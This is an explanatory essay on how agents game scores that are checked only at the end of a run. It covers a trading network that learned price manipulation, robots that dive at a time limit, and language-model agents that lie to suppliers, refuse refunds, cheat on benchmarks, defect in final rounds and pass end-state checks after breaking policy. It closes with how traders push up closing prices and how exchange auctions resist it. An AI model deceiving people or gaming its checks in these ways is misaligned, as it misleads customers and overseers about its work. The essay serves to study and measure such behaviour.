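The network learned a cycle of about 222 days. It buys for about 26 days, then places buy and sell orders at the same time for about 38 days, which in this market pushes the price up without changing what it owns. It then sells for about 130 days and waits about 28 days for the price to recover. A run contained nine of these cycles on average, and the network's portfolio grew by 37.7%. Simple rules such as buying on dips or following the trend all lost a little money.

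Zhou and colleagues also varied the scoring rule, training one version with a bonus for completing cycles and another on the final value of the portfolio alone. The version without the bonus still went through 6 to 11 cycles, compared with 8 to 10 with it, and made more profit from completed trades (51% against 43%). So manipulation didn't depend on directly rewarding behavior that resembled it.

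The network was scored only once, on day 2,000, but it manipulated the price throughout the run, even though it received the day number as an input and could have waited. Each push on the price fades because the simulated price moves back towards its normal level by about 1% of the gap each day. But the network sells while the price is high, and it still has the cash on the last day. Final-state scoring gives an agent a reason to delay manipulation only if the gain would fade before the score is taken.

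The network could also gain from a late push, because the portfolio's final value includes unsold shares at the market price. If it still held shares on day 2,000, pushing the price up that day would raise its score. We can't tell from the number of cycles whether it did this. A direct test would be to train the same network twice, once on the portfolio's final value and once on its average value over the final month, and compare the orders each version places in the last few days.

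The result depends on how prices respond to orders, as it does in the market that Tsaknaki and colleagues built. Here the price moves with the square root of the order's size, so an order four times as large moves it only twice as far. When Zhou and colleagues replaced this with a proportional response in a simplified mathematical version of the market, the self-sustaining cycles disappeared. Removing the small investors' habit of following the trend made almost no difference to the cycles.

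Unlike the traders in Kumar and Seppi's model, the simulated investors also never grow suspicious. They go through nine rounds of the same trick without changing their behaviour.

The search also required at least 64 million trading days of practice, or about a quarter of a million years of real trading, because it evaluated 32,000 versions of the network for 2,000 days each. No trader could get that much practice in a live market, but a firm could train an agent in a simulator and then use it in a real market. Whether the strategy would still work there depends on how closely the simulator matches the market, which none of these experiments tested.

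### What changes when an agent can see the time

Experiments on simulated robots make behavior at the end of a run easier to study, because researchers can show an agent the time left or hide it without changing anything else. When Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues published *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), many standard tasks stopped after a fixed number of steps without telling the agent how many remained. They trained pairs of agents with the same algorithm and gave one agent in each pair the time left as an extra input.

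The simplest task has two states, A and B. The agent starts in A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to B for a reward of 1. It can't leave B, and it loses 1 at every later step. If four steps remain, jumping earns $1 - 3 = -2$. If only one remains, jumping earns 1, because the run ends before the agent loses anything. An agent that sees the clock can learn to wait and jump at the last step, but an agent that can't see it has to follow the same rule in A every time, and its best fixed rule is never to jump.

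The same thing happened with a one-legged robot that learns to hop forward. Pardo and colleagues limited each run to 300 steps and ended it early if the robot fell. The robot earned reward for moving forward and a bonus for each step it stayed up. The agent that could see the time hopped normally until just before the limit and then threw itself forward, in what they call a "photo finish". If the run had continued, the robot would have hit the ground. The agent without a clock didn't learn to do this.

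Nobody had rewarded the robot for diving. For most of the run, a fall loses the robot all the reward it could have received afterwards, but at the last step there is no future reward to lose. The robot gives up its balance much as the shop uses up its stock in December, and this too is a fault only if the designer wanted a robot that could keep going.

The hopper robot still dives at the end of an episode, even though its reward is a running total. Its forward movements, like the shop's monthly changes in cash, add up to the difference between start and finish, so a metre gained by falling at the end counts as much as any other.

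A better-known case also involves falling. In 1994 Karl Sims, a computer-graphics researcher, used simulated evolution to breed virtual creatures that moved quickly over the ground. A tall creature could score well by toppling over, so Sims let each body settle before he began to measure it. Average speed is distance divided by time, so his measure was also close to a score for final position. Toppling is reward hacking but not end-of-episode gaming, because a tower that can't balance falls as soon as the simulation starts, no matter when the run ends. A longer run would make toppling less useful, because a fall adds the same distance only once. The same goes for the hopper's dive, which adds proportionately less to a run of 1,000 steps than to one of 300.

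Agents also take more risks when a deadline is close. In another task from Pardo and colleagues, a car is stuck in a slow queue nine places from an exit, and the agent earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the exit in time and nothing otherwise. Staying in the queue has a 50% chance of moving the car forward. Overtaking has an 80% chance, but also a 10% chance of a crash that ends the run.

When the car is one place from the exit with one step left, overtaking succeeds 80% of the time and staying in the queue succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps left, it is better to stay in the queue first and overtake only if that fails. This succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 88% for overtaking straight away and trying again if the car neither advances nor crashes. The time-aware agent learned to adjust its risks to the time and distance remaining, while agents without the clock settled on various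 fixed mixtures of safe and dangerous moves.

This score penalizes a crash no more than arriving late. Overtaking does improve the agent's chance of reaching the exit, so the agent isn't faking anything. A designer who cared about the other cars would have to include them in the score, and would see the omission most clearly in the last few steps.

Hiding the clock stopped the hopper from diving but caused other problems. An agent that can't see the time gets contradictory training signals, because the same posture is sometimes followed by hundreds more steps of reward and sometimes by none because the run stops. On several of the standard robot tasks, agents without a clock scored lower and learned less steadily. The gap was widest when later rewards counted in full. In that setting, some hoppers without a clock learned to stand still and collect the bonus for staying up.

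Pardo and colleagues propose a different remedy for tasks that have no natural end, where the limit exists only to make training more convenient. A common training method updates the agent's estimate of what a state is worth by comparing it with a target $y$. If the program treats the time limit as a real ending, the target at the last step is just the final reward, $y = r$. Their method adds the estimated value of the state in which the run stopped:

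$$y = r + \gamma\,\hat v(s')$$

Here $\hat v(s')$ is the agent's estimate of the reward it could still have earned from state $s'$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. A fall still counts as a real ending, so the agent gets no credit for future reward after one. An agent that dives at the time limit now loses the reward from future hopping, as it would at any other time. Agents trained this way on runs of only a few hundred steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

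This serves the same purpose as the credit for leftover fish or unsold stock, but the agent learns the right amount from experience, so the designer doesn't have to work it out. Relying on experience is also a weakness, because Pardo and colleagues warn that the method needs reliable predictions. Suppose the shop's agent has only ever borrowed on 30 December, for three days, and every training run stops on the 31st. No run has reached the repayment, so the agent can't learn from experience that the debt makes the closing balance worth less.

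## Do language-model agents game a final check?

Language-model agents often pass a final check after breaking rules during the run, and some lie or withhold refunds to raise a closing balance. But there is little evidence that they time any of this for the moment of scoring. Researchers could attribute the hopping robot's dive to the clock because they had also trained a robot that couldn't see the clock. Hardly anyone has made that comparison with language models outside simple repeated games.

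### What the checker examines

τ-bench and its successor τ²-bench test how well an agent handles requests from a simulated customer of an airline or a shop, for example. The agent has a written policy to follow and tools that read or change a database. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one a correct solution would have left. According to *Veritas* (2026), a study of how to build such checkers, the τ²-bench program can also look for particular tool calls and for required text in the agent's messages.

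*Veritas* counts 24 airline tasks in which the correct solution, such as refusing a request, leaves the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing passes the database comparison on these tasks, and so would an agent that altered a record and then restored it exactly.

Terminal-Bench checks files instead. The agent types commands on a computer, and tests then run on what it leaves behind. *Veritas* started from the correct end states of 33 of these tasks and derived 133 variants, some deliberately corrupted. The official tests accepted 44 variants, of which 15 were equivalent in effect to the original, so up to 29 faulty end states passed. Because researchers planted these faults, the result shows what the tests can miss but not whether agents take advantage of it.

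*Vending-Bench 2* scores agents only on their closing bank balance, and its instructions tell them that unrealized profits don't count. Customers' cash reaches the account only when the agent collects it from the machine, so emptying the machine on the last day is simply good play. In the original version, Backlund and Petersson also counted uncollected cash, so collecting it on the last day made no difference to the score.

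The way a run ends can also change its score for reasons unrelated to the agent's conduct. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) explains that τ-bench calculates a reward only if the agent calls a tool that ends the episode or the simulated customer sends a stop signal. One general-purpose agent program often sent a closing message and quit before either happened, so the grader never ran. Grading those runs afterwards closed the program's overall gap with a rival and reversed 48 of the 351 pairwise rankings among 27 sets of runs. Most of the gain came from tasks that count as passed when the database is left unchanged.

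### A violation undone before the end

Developers also use end-state checks as a training signal. Yu, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *CrossEnv*, generate practice tasks that span several simulated services, such as flights, hotels and restaurants, and train agents on them by reinforcement learning. Each run earns one reward at the end:

$$R = 0.85(P_T - P_0) - 0.20(V_T - V_0) - 0.01\,n_{\text{invalid}} + 0.10\,I_F + 0.05\,I_F I_D\,e$$

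Here $P$ is the weighted share of task checks that pass and $V$ is the weighted share of constraints violated, each measured at the start (0) and at the end ($T$). $n_{\text{invalid}}$ is the number of invalid actions. $I_F$ is 1 if every execution check passes and the final answer is valid, and $I_D$ is 1 if the agent followed the procedure for finding its tools. The last factor, $e$, lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for shorter runs.

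Suppose an agent is arranging a trip, and one of four equally weighted constraints is that the customer's calendar stays private. The agent makes the calendar public so that a booking service can read it, books the trip, and makes the calendar private again. No constraint is violated at the start or the end, so $V_0$ and $V_T$ are both 0 and the second term deducts nothing. If the agent had left the calendar public, $V_T$ would be 0.25 and the term would deduct 0.05. In both cases, strangers could read the calendar for much of the run.

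Undoing the violation also barely lowers the score. On tasks with three or more services, $e$ falls by 0.1 for each turn between the thirtieth and the fortieth. Two extra turns, one to open the calendar and one to close it, therefore lower the score by at most 0.01, and not at all in a run of under thirty turns.

The example works only for a constraint on something the agent can restore. If the constraint were that no email goes to outsiders, a sent message could remain in the records and count as a violation at the end. The *CrossEnv* checks also use the outputs of the agent's tools during the episode, so a designer could write one that detects the change to the calendar. Yu and colleagues don't report agents that undo violations before the end. Their formula would not penalise this behaviour, but that isn't evidence that training produced it.

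Some test environments prevent agents from undoing a wrong change before the final check. *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) describes one in which a program compares the final database with a target, and no tool can return the database to an earlier state.

### Passing runs that broke rules

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) examined how often agents pass τ-bench after breaking rules. They ran three models four times on each task, then re-graded the runs using GPT-5, which read each transcript alongside the policy and the correct solution. A run kept its pass only if the agent met six further conditions: it followed the policy, described the policy accurately, reported data accurately, did what it claimed to have done, respected the customer's stated wishes and answered the customer's questions.

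| Model | Retail, passed | Retail, passed and met all six | Airline, passed | Airline, passed and met all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

About 27% of GPT-5's passing runs failed at least one condition, as did 78% of Mistral's passing runs on the airline tasks. Re-grading also changed the models' ranking on the retail tasks, where Mistral had beaten Kimi on the official score.

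GPT-5's own runs were among those it judged, which is a reason for caution, but Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline runs it had marked down and agreed with its judgment on 94 to 95% of them. This check covered only flagged runs, so it can't measure how many violations GPT-5 missed.

Most of the violations were things the agents said. In the airline runs, actions that broke the policy made up 35% of GPT-5's violations, 30% of Kimi's and 24% of Mistral's. More than half of the violations by Kimi and Mistral were false statements about the rules or the data, such as an invented flight detail. A database comparison can't detect false statements at any point in the run, because they don't change the database.

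A higher rate can reflect less serious behavior. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one procedural violation in 48 of the 58 runs (83%) in which an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earned a perfect τ²-bench score. But the most common violation across all the model's runs was messaging the customer and calling a tool in the same turn, which the protocol forbids but which needn't harm anyone.

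People also disagree about what counts as following a policy. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), human annotators gave the same verdict on policy compliance in τ²-bench runs only 65 to 74% of the time. No automatic evaluator matched the human labels better than a rule that marked every run compliant.

In some tests, most runs that pass the final check break no rules along the way. In *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, Min-Young Yu (2026) gave a small model simulated banking, travel and office tasks with misleading instructions planted in the data. A program checked each tool call against a written policy. Most of the successful runs contained no call that the program would have blocked, so when Yu trained the model on its own successes, leaving out the runs that did made little difference.

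On τ²-bench, a forbidden change can leave the database wrong, so the run fails the final check. *NOMOS* (2026) adds a gate that blocks forbidden tool calls before they take effect, and with it the agent succeeded more often on the airline tasks. Blocking a cancellation that the policy forbids prevents it from spoiling the final database and lets the agent try something else. A final check can therefore deter rule-breaking quite well when the damage lasts and appears in the state being checked.

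Agents seldom needed to take an unauthorized step to finish a task. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), eight models attempted 648 tasks four times each. For 86% of the tasks, at least one run succeeded without an unauthorized step. Only 35 tasks (about 5%) had an unauthorized step in every successful run.

These studies don't directly address the timing of violations. They report how many runs went wrong or what kind of rule the agent broke, so a false statement in the second message counts the same as one in the last. Evidence of end-of-episode gaming would be violations that cluster just before the check, or that the agent undoes just in time for it. The judge that Cao and colleagues used assigns each failure to a turn, so a follow-up could look for such a cluster in existing transcripts.

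Some newer tests avoid part of the problem by recording more than the final state. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), where agents act for patients, a strict pass requires the right outcome, permission for each protected operation, a confirmed source for each fact used, and no prohibited action. The scoring program checks a log of the whole run, so an agent that sends a patient's records without consent fails even if the final appointment is correct.

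General cheating rates have the same gap. NIST, the US standards agency, defines cheating on evaluations as any solution that violates the evaluator's intent, even if the instructions didn't forbid it. Its examples from 2025 include models that changed the scoring code, looked up answers online or found a later version of the software they were supposed to repair. A model can do any of these early in a run.

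NIST also describes a study in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built versions of common benchmarks that no honest solution could pass. Some leading models cheated in a majority of cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often. These rates don't show when in a run the models cheated, so a high rate isn't evidence of last-moment manipulation.

### A year that ends in one balance

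Business simulations are a better place to look, because they last long enough for early and late conduct to differ, and the agent knows the date. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models lied to suppliers. GPT-6 Sol also kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 wrote in its own notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

The lies that have dates are spread throughout the year. On day 6 of one run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00 for sodas, when it had just paid $1.35, and the supplier matched the false price. On day 200 of another run, the model understated the prices it had paid by about a fifth and presented them as a former distributor's prices. Grok 4.7 misquoted a rival wholesaler on day 303.

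A cheaper supplier on day 6 improves the balance for the rest of the year. The model would have the same reason to lie if it were scored on its average balance over the year instead of its final balance, so this reward hacking doesn't depend on when the balance is checked. Lying also wasn't necessary for a high score. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average balance, $15,515, and Andon Labs never caught it lying.

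Refunds would make a better test. Refusing a refund saves money at once, and any harm to later sales matters less as the year runs out. An agent gaming the final check would pay refunds early in the year and refuse them near the end. Andon Labs reports that Grok 4.7 refused most customer refunds and that Opus 5.5 also refused refunds, but these findings don't show whether either model became less generous over the year.

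A slide from an Andon Labs talk at AI Engineer (2026), a developer conference, shows the same pressure in a decision about a single refund. Claude Opus 4.6 had promised a customer $3.50 but had not sent it, and it weighed the promise against the thought that "every dollar counts". The objective of maximizing money is enough to explain this hesitation, without appealing to a deadline.

Running down stock is the late-episode behaviour with the clearest evidence. GPT-6 Astra did this in the *CEO Arena* run described earlier, though in that run it was sensible play, not cheating.

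Even a sharp fall in orders near the end may not be a response to the deadline. When Backlund and Petersson ran the first version of Vending-Bench, every model they tested eventually stagnated on average, and some runs ended with the agent no longer selling anything. Someone who saw only the last weeks of those runs might have thought the agent was winding down on purpose. The best models on *Vending-Bench 2* use their tools at a steady rate throughout the year, so a sudden change in December would be stronger evidence of a response to the deadline than it was in the first version.

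A final check that is far off can also make an agent more patient. In Claude Fable 5's best run of Chen and colleagues' simulated software company, cash fell from $1 million to about $626,000 by day 30 while the agent spent money on developing the product and attracting new customers. The agent finished with $12.6 million. The early dip would have lowered a score based on the average cash balance over the run, though in this case the later growth would have outweighed it.

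*AhaBench* (2026) reports both kinds of number for the same runs of a vending business. Let $p(d)$ be the total profit up to the end of day $d$. Final profit is $p(365)$, and the time-averaged figure is

$$A = \frac{1}{365}\sum_{d=1}^{365} p(d)$$

$A$ is the average of 365 daily totals, so a dollar earned on the first day adds 365 times as much to it as a dollar earned on the last. A $5,000 windfall on day 365 adds $5,000 to final profit but less than $14 to $A$. A last-day push therefore does little to raise $A$, but the measure also favours quick profits over slow investments.

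However, *AhaBench* calculates both numbers after the fact, from agents that had one set of instructions. It can show that the two measures rank a pair of agents differently, but not that either measure changes what an agent does. No published study appears to give the same language-model agent a final-state score in one set of runs and an averaged score in another, then compare how it behaves in the last few days. Vending-Bench would suit this experiment well. Researchers would only need to change the sentence about scoring and record orders, refunds and unpaid bills by day.

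### Defecting in the last round

Repeated games come closest to that experiment, because researchers can tell a model how many rounds there will be or leave the ending uncertain. The score is usually the sum of the payoffs from every round, so a late betrayal comes from knowing when the game ends, not from final-state scoring.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) had 25 models play ten-round cooperation games, 7,668 sequences in all. It measures the endgame effect as the rate of cooperation in round 10 minus the rate in round 9. Some models still cooperated more than half the time in round 10, when the other player could no longer retaliate. Others cooperated in more than half of the games in round 9 but in fewer than a tenth in round 10, a drop of at least 40 percentage points. A third group hardly cooperated in any round, so their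 rate had little room to fall at the end.

The middle pattern is the clearest sign in this literature that a language model can behave well until good behaviour no longer benefits it. But there is less evidence on any one model than the total number of games suggests, because some of the frontier models played as few as seven each.

A model can also respond to a deadline without changing its behaviour in the last round. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a model with 32 billion parameters cooperated more when the game's ending was uncertain than when it was fixed, by 1.8 to 3.3 of the game's tokens. People usually cooperate less in the final round of the fixed version, but the model did not. Smaller models behaved the same under both endings.

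The study concludes that the model had learned to associate fixed endings with lower cooperation, and wasn't working backwards from the last round. It suggests that backward induction may appear only in larger models. If so, last-round defection should become more common as models improve, and tests on small models will understate it.

An agent can't time its gaming for the end of an episode if it doesn't know when the episode will end. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) ran games of 15 rounds and told the models the current round but not the last one. Cooperation stayed between 89 and 95% through round 15. The first version of the study compared this with the prediction that players who know when the game ends will defect in every round. The revised version withdrew the comparison because the models couldn't know which round was the last.

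When a game ends at random, a model may mention that the end is probably near without changing how it plays. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), each round had a fixed chance of being the last. When that chance was 75%, a player could expect only a third of a further round on average, so there was little future cooperation to protect. In those games, Google's Gemini mentioned how many rounds might remain in 146 of 148 explanations. OpenAI's model did so in 3 of 10, and in one of those it cited the 75% chance but still cooperated to try to build trust.

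These games have simple payoffs and few moves, so the last round is much easier to recognise than the last profitable moment in a year of vending. Some models exploit a known ending when the opportunity is plain, but these results don't show how often an agent would find such an opportunity for itself during a complicated job.

### Running short of time or context

An agent's run can also end for a reason unrelated to the task. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long run may fill it. In September 2025 Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts or left work unfinished when it estimated that it was near that limit. The model often underestimated how much room it had left, so it sometimes rushed when it still had plenty. Cognition worked around this by giving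 the model a much larger window and letting it use only part of that window.

This is the closest evidence from language models to the hopping robot. The model's behavior changed as an ending approached, and changed back when the ending appeared to be further away. But Cognition reported only what its engineers noticed while rebuilding a product, without a rate or a controlled comparison. Hurrying also isn't gaming unless it raises the score. A shortcut that leaves the software broken will fail a decent test, so an agent about to run out of context gains more from one that passes the tests and skips the rest of the job.

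The usual way of recording time limits doesn't show whether an agent abandoned careful work near the end. *Permission Denied* (2026), a study of coding agents under strict security policies, sorts failed runs by when they stop. A run that uses at least 95% of its time budget counts as a timeout, and one among the shortest tenth of runs on the task counts as an early stop. Apart from a few technical errors, the rest count as wrong solutions. An agent that abandoned careful work at 90% of its budget and submitted a poor answer would therefore be grouped with agents that were wrong from the start. If its hurried answer passed, the run wouldn't be classified at all, because the study sorts only failures.

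## How were closing prices gamed, and what did exchanges change?

Studies of language models rarely record when in a run an agent misbehaves, but exchanges timestamp every trade. Their records show unusual buying in the last minutes before important closing prices are set, followed by a drop in price the next day. This suggests that some traders pushed prices up just long enough to affect the close. Many exchanges responded by setting the closing price in an auction, which makes manipulation more expensive but hasn't always stopped it.

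### Fund managers at the end of the quarter

Newspapers and investors compare mutual funds over calendar quarters and years, so a manager gains most from high closing prices on the last day of a quarter. Just before the close, the manager can push those prices up by buying more of the shares the fund already owns. The next quarter then starts from an inflated price, so the gain comes out of that quarter's return, much as the shop's agent would have to repay the cash it borrowed on 30 December.

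*Leaning for the Tape* (Carhart, Kaniel and colleagues, 2002) tests for this pattern in nine indices of US funds between July 1992 and July 2000. The study subtracted the return on funds that track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, from each fund index's return, and estimated how far the difference departed from normal around the end of each quarter. The table shows the results for funds that invest in growing companies, in percentage points.

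| Size of companies held | Last day of the year | Next day | Last day of other quarters | Next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | +1.74 | −0.96 | +0.87 | −0.83 |
| Medium | +1.57 | −0.78 | +0.69 | −0.82 |
| Large | +0.37 | −0.33 | +0.15 | −0.17 |

The effect is largest for small companies, whose shares trade less and whose prices are easier to move. In months that don't end a quarter, prices rise only slightly on the last day and barely fall afterwards, which counts against explanations based on monthly payments into funds. Tax can't be the whole explanation, because the pattern also appears at the end of March, June and September.

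In a separate set of 2,829 funds, about half beat the S&P 500 on an ordinary day. On the last day of the year, 80% did, and on the next trading day only 37% did.

Carhart and colleagues found no sign that many fund managers just short of the S&P 500 pushed up closing prices to beat it. These managers might seem to have the most to gain, since a small increase would let them advertise that they had beaten the index. If many had pushed prices up, few funds would have finished just below the index and many just above. Over fourteen years, 86 funds finished 0.1 percentage points below the index, 81 level with it and 74 the same distance above.

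The leading funds showed the largest effect. On the last day of the year, the top 5% beat the S&P 500 by 1.11 percentage points on average and the other funds by 0.62. The leaders also fell further behind the index the next day. Earlier research had found that new money goes disproportionately to top-ranked funds, so an extra point of return is worth more to a leader than to a middling fund, even one that needs it to beat the index for the year.

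The timing within the day is also consistent with gaming of closing prices. Shares in the smallest fifth of companies rose by an extra 1.12% in the last half-hour of the year and by an extra 0.26% in the last half-hour of other quarters. The number of trades in that half-hour was 17% above normal at the end of the year and 14% above at the end of other quarters, peaking in the last five minutes.

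Carhart and colleagues had no records of who placed the orders, so they could show only that shares held by the best-performing funds rose more at the end of the year than other shares of similar size and recent performance. Small companies' shares also kept much of their year-end gain the next day, so tax-related trading probably explains part of that gain. The evidence is cleaner for the other quarters, when share prices did fall back.

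Hedge funds, which are private funds for wealthy investors and institutions, left a similar pattern in stock prices. *Do Hedge Funds Manipulate Stock Prices?* (Ben-David, Franzoni and colleagues, 2013) examined the 25% of stocks in which hedge funds held the largest stakes. These stocks rose by an abnormal 0.30% on the last day of the quarter and lost 0.25% the next day. Much of the gain came in the last minutes of trading.

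*Do hedge funds still manipulate stock prices?* (2025) confirms the pattern for 2000 to 2010 but finds no evidence of it from 2011 to 2019. In the later period, a good end to the quarter no longer brought a hedge fund new money, so funds had much less to gain from pushing up prices. The study also links the decline to lawsuits by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, and to press coverage of hedge-fund fraud. These are correlations, and the study can't completely separate their effects, but they suggest that people stop manipulating a measure when they are no longer rewarded for it.

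### Cases that reached a regulator

Legal records identify which stocks were manipulated and on which days, while fund returns can only suggest manipulation. *Measuring closing price manipulation* (Comerton-Forde and Putniņš, 2007), an early version of an article published in 2011, collects 160 instances from six cases in the United States and Canada, counting one stock manipulated on one day as an instance. The four exchanges involved used the price of the last trade before 4 p.m. as the closing price, and some manipulators could move it by buying only 100 shares.

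Comerton-Forde and Putniņš estimated the effect of manipulation by comparing each stock's behaviour at the end of the day with its earlier trading, then subtracting the same change in other stocks on the exchange. On this measure, manipulation raised the price by 1.41% at the end of the day. A comparison with similar stocks on the same day gave 2.25%. The rate of trading more than tripled, and by 11 o'clock the next morning the price had fallen by about as much as it had risen.

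Thinly traded shares rose by 2.18%, compared with 1.07% for more heavily traded ones. A manipulator in a thinly traded stock faces fewer orders on the other side and is more likely to make the last trade.

Regulators are more likely to notice large price jumps, so prosecuted cases could exaggerate the effect of typical manipulation. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš think their sample is less biased in this way than it could be. The six cases contain about 27 instances of manipulation each, and investigators probably found most of these instances by going through the records of a trader who had already attracted attention.

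Late volume, a price jump and a reversal appear in all these studies. The reversal is the most informative, because there is no reason for a price that rose on good news shortly before the close to fall again the next morning. However, a large enough honest order can produce the same pattern. Carhart and colleagues cite earlier research which found that shares of companies newly added to the S&P 500 rose by more than 3% when the addition was announced and lost all of that within two weeks. Funds that track the index caused the rise because they had to buy the shares, though they would have preferred a lower price.

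### Estimating what nobody caught

The number of prosecutions depends on regulators' efforts as well as traders' conduct. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš (2014), in *Stock Price Manipulation*, tried to separate the two with a method called detection-controlled estimation.

Suppose 100 people include 20 manipulators, ten of them clever and ten not. Regulators catch nine of the less clever manipulators but only one of the clever ones, so counting prosecutions gives 10, half the true number. Suppose also that the manipulators are exactly the people who don't mind taking risks. Among the less clever people, nine of the ten risk-takers are found to be manipulators. Applying the same proportion to the ten clever risk-takers gives another nine, which raises the estimate to 18, much closer to the true 20.

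The method needs a variable that affects either whether people manipulate closing prices or whether regulators catch them, but not both. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš use the order of events to find such variables. The size of the price jump and the reversal the next morning help regulators detect manipulation, but the manipulator can't have seen either when deciding whether to act. Option expiry dates and quarter ends affect the motive to manipulate.

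They fitted the model to 184 prosecuted instances and about 1.25 million other closing prices. It implies that about 1% of closing prices are manipulated, or two or three days a year for an average stock. For every prosecuted instance, 308 to 326 others go undetected or unprosecuted. Manipulation is more common at the end of a month or quarter, particularly in stocks that mutual funds own heavily.

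These figures are far less certain than their narrow range suggests. The 184 instances come from only eight legal cases, and the method assumes that manipulators who escaped prosecution have something in common with those who were prosecuted. The estimate would leave out any type of manipulation that resembled none of the known cases. Even so, the number of prosecutions is clearly a poor guide to how often traders manipulate closing prices.

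### How an auction chooses a price

In ordinary trading, a buyer and a seller trade as soon as their prices meet, but in a closing auction everyone waits several minutes for a single price. A limit order sets the most a buyer will pay or the least a seller will accept, while a market order accepts any price. Suppose traders submit the following orders for a share that has been trading at about £100.

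| Order | Shares to buy | Shares to sell |
|---|---|---|
| Market order | 300 | 200 |
| Limit of £99 | 600 | 400 |
| Limit of £100 | 500 | 500 |
| Limit of £101 | 400 | 700 |

For each possible price, the exchange adds up the shares that traders are willing to buy and the shares they are willing to sell. At £100, buyers with market orders or limits of £100 or £101 want 1,200 shares in total. Sellers with market orders or limits of £99 or £100 offer 1,100.

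| Price | Shares wanted | Shares offered | Shares that can trade | Left unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £99 | 1,800 | 600 | 600 | 1,200 |
| £100 | 1,200 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 100 |
| £101 | 700 | 1,800 | 700 | 1,100 |

The closing price is £100 because the most shares can trade at that price. Everyone whose order goes through pays or receives £100, including the buyers who would have paid £101. If two prices allowed the same number of shares to trade, the Indian exchanges would choose the one that left fewer shares unmatched, according to the broker HDFC Sky.

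Now a trader who wants a high close adds a market order to buy 500 shares. At £100, 1,100 shares can still trade, because sellers offer no more at that price. At £101, the number rises from 700 to 1,200, so the share closes at £101. An order for 400 shares or fewer would have left the close at £100. If the exchange had instead used the price of the last trade, and the lowest asking price was £101, buying one share just before the close would have been enough to set the close at £101.

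Pooling the orders makes it more expensive to push the price, and the cost rises with the size of the pool. If every order in the book were ten times as large, the trader would need more than 4,000 shares. But the auction doesn't change what she earns from the derivative described earlier, which pays £10,000 for every extra pound on the closing price. If she buys 500 shares at £101 and sells them the next day at £100, she loses £500 on the shares and is still £9,500 ahead.

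### What the safeguards are for

During the auction, exchanges usually publish an indicative price, the price at which the shares would trade if the auction ended at that moment. They may also publish the imbalance, the number of shares that would be left over on one side. If the trader places her order early, other people will see the indicative price rise to £101. Someone who thinks the share is worth £100 can then offer 200 more at that price, which raises the number that can trade at £100 to 1,300 and returns the indicative price to £100.

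*Pricing accuracy, liquidity and trader behavior with closing price manipulation*, by Comerton-Forde and Putniņš, describes a laboratory market in which ordinary traders tried to profit by trading against a manipulator, but manipulation still made prices less accurate. The mere possibility of manipulation also made participants less willing to trade.

Other traders can't react to an order that arrives in the last second. Many exchanges therefore end the closing auction at a random moment within a short window, so a trader who waits for the last second may miss it.

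Without limits on cancelling orders, a trader could bluff by placing a large buy order to raise the indicative price, waiting for other buyers to follow, and withdrawing the order just before the auction ends. If the exchange doesn't allow cancellations in the last few minutes, anyone who displays an order then must be prepared to trade on it.

A price band keeps the closing price within a set distance of a reference price. With a 3% band around £100, the trader can gain at most £30,000 on her derivative, however many shares she buys. A band doesn't stop her from moving the price within it, and it blocks larger moves even when news justifies them. Some exchanges instead extend the auction when the indicative price moves too far. This doesn't cap the price, but it gives other traders more time to decide whether the move makes sense.

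### From Paris to Toronto

The Paris stock exchange provides some of the best early evidence that a closing auction helps. Research reviewed by Comerton-Forde and Putniņš in *Measuring closing price manipulation* found that, before the auction, volatility, trading volume and the gap between buying and selling prices jumped there in the last minute of the day. Hillion and Suominen attributed this to manipulation. Paris introduced a closing auction for less active shares in 1996 and for the most active ones in 1998. One study found that abnormal end-of-day returns then disappeared, and another found that closing prices reflected information better.

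London and Singapore adopted closing auctions in 2000. Toronto followed in 2004, as did the American exchange Nasdaq with its Closing Cross. As the order book above would suggest, auctions did not end manipulation. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš note examples from after exchanges introduced them, and Sun-Joong Yoon (2015) reports the same of the Korea Exchange, where most cases seemed to involve derivatives.

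More recent European evidence suggests that deeper auctions produce better prices. In *Effects of MiFID II on stock price formation*, Derksen, Kleijn and de Vilder (2020) studied STOXX Europe 600 companies before and after new EU trading rules took effect in January 2018. In 2017, prices tended to correct the day after a large move in the closing auction. In 2018 that tendency vanished, even though prices moved more in the auction.

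Over the same period, the auction's share of the day's trading grew. The increase came mainly from limit orders, which add depth because they wait at stated prices, rather than from market orders. Derksen and colleagues conclude that the extra orders helped the auction find a better price. They compared only one year on each side of the change and weren't studying manipulation directly. But if pushing the closing price leads to a reversal the next day, the disappearance of reversals means that pushes had less effect or became less common.

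### Hong Kong withdraws its auction

Hong Kong Exchanges and Clearing (HKEx), which runs the stock exchange, introduced its first closing auction in 2008 and kept it for less than a year. The ten-minute auction had no limit on price movements and ended at a fixed time, and some share prices swung sharply in its last minutes. By February 2009, HKEx had consulted the market and approved a price limit for the auction.

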